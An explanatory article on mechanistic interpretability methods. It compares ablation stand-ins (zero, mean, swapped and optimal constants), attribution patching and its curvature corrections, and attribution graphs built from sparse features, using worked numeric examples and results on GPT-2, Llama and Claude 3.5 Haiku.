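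The output scale also affected the results. After the swap, the probability of the right name was only 0.03, so no unit could score below −0.03 on the probability scale. One head that works against the right answer scored −0.022, too close to the average for Zhang and Nanda's test to detect. The difference between the two names' logits has no such lower limit, and the test did detect the head when it used that measure.

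The advantage of swapped activations is that each is a value the unit actually takes on some prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use them for this reason in *MIB*, a benchmark of methods for finding the important parts of a model. They point out that the second prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces John's name with a random one, the scores measure what made the model choose Mary over a random person, not over John. A unit with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model needs that unit to do the task.

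### The stand-in that does the least damage

An ablation can harm a model's predictions in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call *deletion* and *spoofing* in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information that the unit carried about the prompt, and only this harm shows what the unit contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, for example by making the model treat the prompt as a different one.

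To reduce spoofing, they choose the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the unit always outputs a

The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. A program finds a* by trial and adjustment, as in training a network. No stand-in that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than a*, because any such stand-in is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture can't do less damage than the best constant in it. Any damage beyond that of a* is therefore due to spoofing.

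Li and Janson compared the replacement activations on the attention heads and neuron layers of GPT-2 small, using the same two-name task. The first column of numbers shows, for the median unit, the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method.

| Stand-in | Optimal damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
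| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median unit, zero ablation made the damage look nine times as large as the optimal damage. Activations from random prompts did nearly twice as much damage as averages, as we would expect even in a very simple model. If the output is linear and the loss is the squared error, the average is the best constant, and a random draw doubles its loss because the replacement varies as much as the original. GPT-2 is not that simple, since its averages did three times the optimal damage.

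These scores measure damage to the original predictions, so they can't be negative. A unit that supports the right answer and one that opposes it both score above zero. Li and Janson's constant depends on the task, so a unit's scores on two tasks have different baselines. The least damage shows how well the model could do without the unit, but explaining why the model answered two particular prompts differently requires swapped activations.

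The stand-in matters even more when researchers replace many units at once. A *circuit* is a small set of units and connections that is supposed to explain some behaviour, and researchers usually test it by replacing everything else. For circuits of 1,000 connections, Li and Janson found that loss was 32% lower with optimal constants than with counterfactual prompts, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random prompts.

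Li and Janson also examined a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade one. With the other stand-ins, circuits that were smaller than the handmade one had losses 84–85% lower, which would mean that the careful manual work was badly flawed. Li and Janson think it more likely that those stand-ins exaggerate the loss. This is a sensible argument, but it assumes that the handmade circuit is good.

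Circuit scores also have a zero that depends on the stand-in. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues uses

(circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

where each term is a difference between two logits. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a model with every unit replaced. Suppose the full model reaches 4 and the circuit 3. If replacing everything gives 0, the circuit scores 0.75, but if it gives −4, the same circuit output scores 0.875.

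### Does the choice matter in newer models?

GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case for zero ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the 1% of units most involved in various rules of grammar and measured how much accuracy fell when they were ablated. In five of the seven model families it discusses, including Llama and Mistral, the drops in accuracy from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the five families with high correlations, average activations were around 0.0001 or less, so replacing an activation with the average was nearly the same as replacing it with zero. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero.

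*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little difference between zeros and averages in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating five attention heads lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. The gap is smaller than the variation between repeated samples of the problems.

Smaller effects can depend entirely on which value replaces the original activation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit works better on the range of inputs used to find it than on other ranges. With swapped activations, the circuit had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. With averages, the advantage wasn't significant in any model, and with zeros it was reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the swapped activations, not from real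 specialisation.

### Attribution patching

Replacing activations one at a time requires a separate run for every unit and prompt. Scoring connections takes longer still, since even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from slopes. Let a be a unit's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the other prompt, and M the output. For a small change,

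M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a at a

One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives every slope. Hanna and colleagues observe that this method is gradient × input with a nonzero baseline. It estimates the change the replacement causes, so a unit that supports the output gets a negative number. For unit 1, the estimate is (1.0 − 5.0) × 2 = −8, whereas the table of contributions had 8.

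Like gradient × input, the estimate fails when the slope changes between a and a′. For example, min(a, 1) is flat above a = 1, so the estimate for a = 3 and a′ = 0 is no change, though the output falls by 1. Using the slope at a′ instead would give a fall of 3. *AtP* (2024) found two types of missed effect like the first. One arises when attention is already saturated, and the paper corrected it by recalculating the attention exactly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) also found overestimates. Its estimates were typically about twice the measured effects and only weakly related to them (R² = 0.27).

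Researchers often measure how far the predictions have moved from the original ones. On the original prompt this distance is 0, its lowest possible value, so its slope is also 0 for every unit, and every estimate computed from that slope is zero.

Hanna and colleagues deal with flat slopes by borrowing from integrated gradients. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, find the slope for each blend, and multiply the average slope by the difference in activations. Five blends were enough in their tests. In the example, if we take five evenly spaced points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first has a slope of 1, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6. That is closer to −1 than the estimate from either end alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) warns that, in the benchmark's version of this method, a single step takes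 the slope at the other prompt instead of the original, so even with one step the method differs from attribution patching.

When used to choose circuits in GPT-2 small, the method matched or beat plain attribution patching on all six tasks tested. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections, partly because it missed an essential link from the input to the first neuron layer. On the task with two names, though, both methods recovered only about 60% of the model's behaviour, while exact patching soon passed 80%.

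Averaging the slopes made the estimates correlate better with the exact effects and improved the ranking of the top 50 or so connections, but it worsened the ranking of all connections. One reason may be that the method blends the inputs, so the unit's own activation may not move in a straight line between its two values. The estimates therefore won't necessarily approach the exact effects, however many blends the program uses.

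More recent work corrects the estimates directly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation, which accounts for curvature:

½ × (a′ − a)² × ∂²M/∂a² at a

If M = a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The slope alone predicts a rise of 4, and the curvature term supplies the other 4. The larger the curvature term is relative to the slope term, the less reliable the slope-only estimate. A suggested threshold for checking a unit is a ratio above about 0.3. For one attention head in GPT-2, the ratio was 1.32, and attribution patching had underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

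For large changes, they split the distance into steps and apply the correction at each step. The table shows the average error for the five units with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
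| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

These integrated gradients move one unit's activation at a time, so with enough points they would give the exact effect. The corrections work well on some tasks, but a single correction doubled Pythia's error, and none helped much with factual recall, probably because the output there changes too unevenly between a and a′ for a few steps to capture.

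Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the errors either, because a unit's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt with the same sign, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They measured the exact effects on a few prompts and used the typical errors to correct the estimates for the others. This reduced the error by 75–79% for average effects on factual recall, but by at most 26% within a single prompt.

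### Attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers increasingly score *features* instead. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a language model's neuron layers from millions of features, nearly all of which are off at any moment. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous name. An *attribution graph* shows how, on one prompt, the active features influenced one another and the next token.

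Each connection, or edge, has a score:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the slope of t's input with respect to s. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt, which makes the features' influence on one another linear up to the threshold at which a feature switches on. Within this simplified model, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, with no error from saturation. However, the graph leaves out any influence on the attention patterns. When the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through attention.

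The edge formula is gradient × input with a zero baseline, so an inactive feature has no outgoing edges, whatever its weights. Inactive features don't appear in the graph. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* follows the same convention and calculates effects only for active features.

Zero is a much better baseline for these features than for ordinary units. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features out of 30 million were active on each token, or about one in 128,000. If a feature is active that rarely and has an activation of 8 when it is, its average activation is about 0.00006, so zero and mean ablation give nearly the same score. Zero is also a normal value for the feature, and it means that the feature's input did not reach the threshold. Leaving out the inactive features also makes the graphs small enough to study.

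A feature can be off because other features suppress it, and that may be the most important fact about the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, we need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but by default the attribution graph omits those features and the edges into them.

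Suppose a question adds 4 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, and a familiar name subtracts 6. The total is −2, so the feature is off. With an unfamiliar name, the total is 4 and the feature is on. If the feature's weight to the words "I don't know" is 2, its contribution with the familiar name is 0 measured from zero, and −8 measured from its activation with the unfamiliar name. Both numbers are correct, but −8 is more useful to someone investigating the invented answer. Zero may be the feature's usual value across all text even if the feature is on for most questions about unfamiliar people.

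Combining many prompts doesn't solve the problem. To find connections that matter across a dataset, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. If one feature always prevents the other from switching on, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a score of zero. The researchers acknowledge that this measure handles inhibition poorly.

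Their own remedy was to compare pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and examine every feature that was active on at least one of them. This works only if the researcher already knows roughly what to contrast. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would turn on if one other feature were ablated. In the example, removing the familiar name's feature would raise the total from −2 to 4 and switch the "can't answer" feature on. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, measure how strongly a prompt pushes an inactive feature towards firing and how strongly active features suppress it. This helps separate suppressed features from those that the prompt never triggered.
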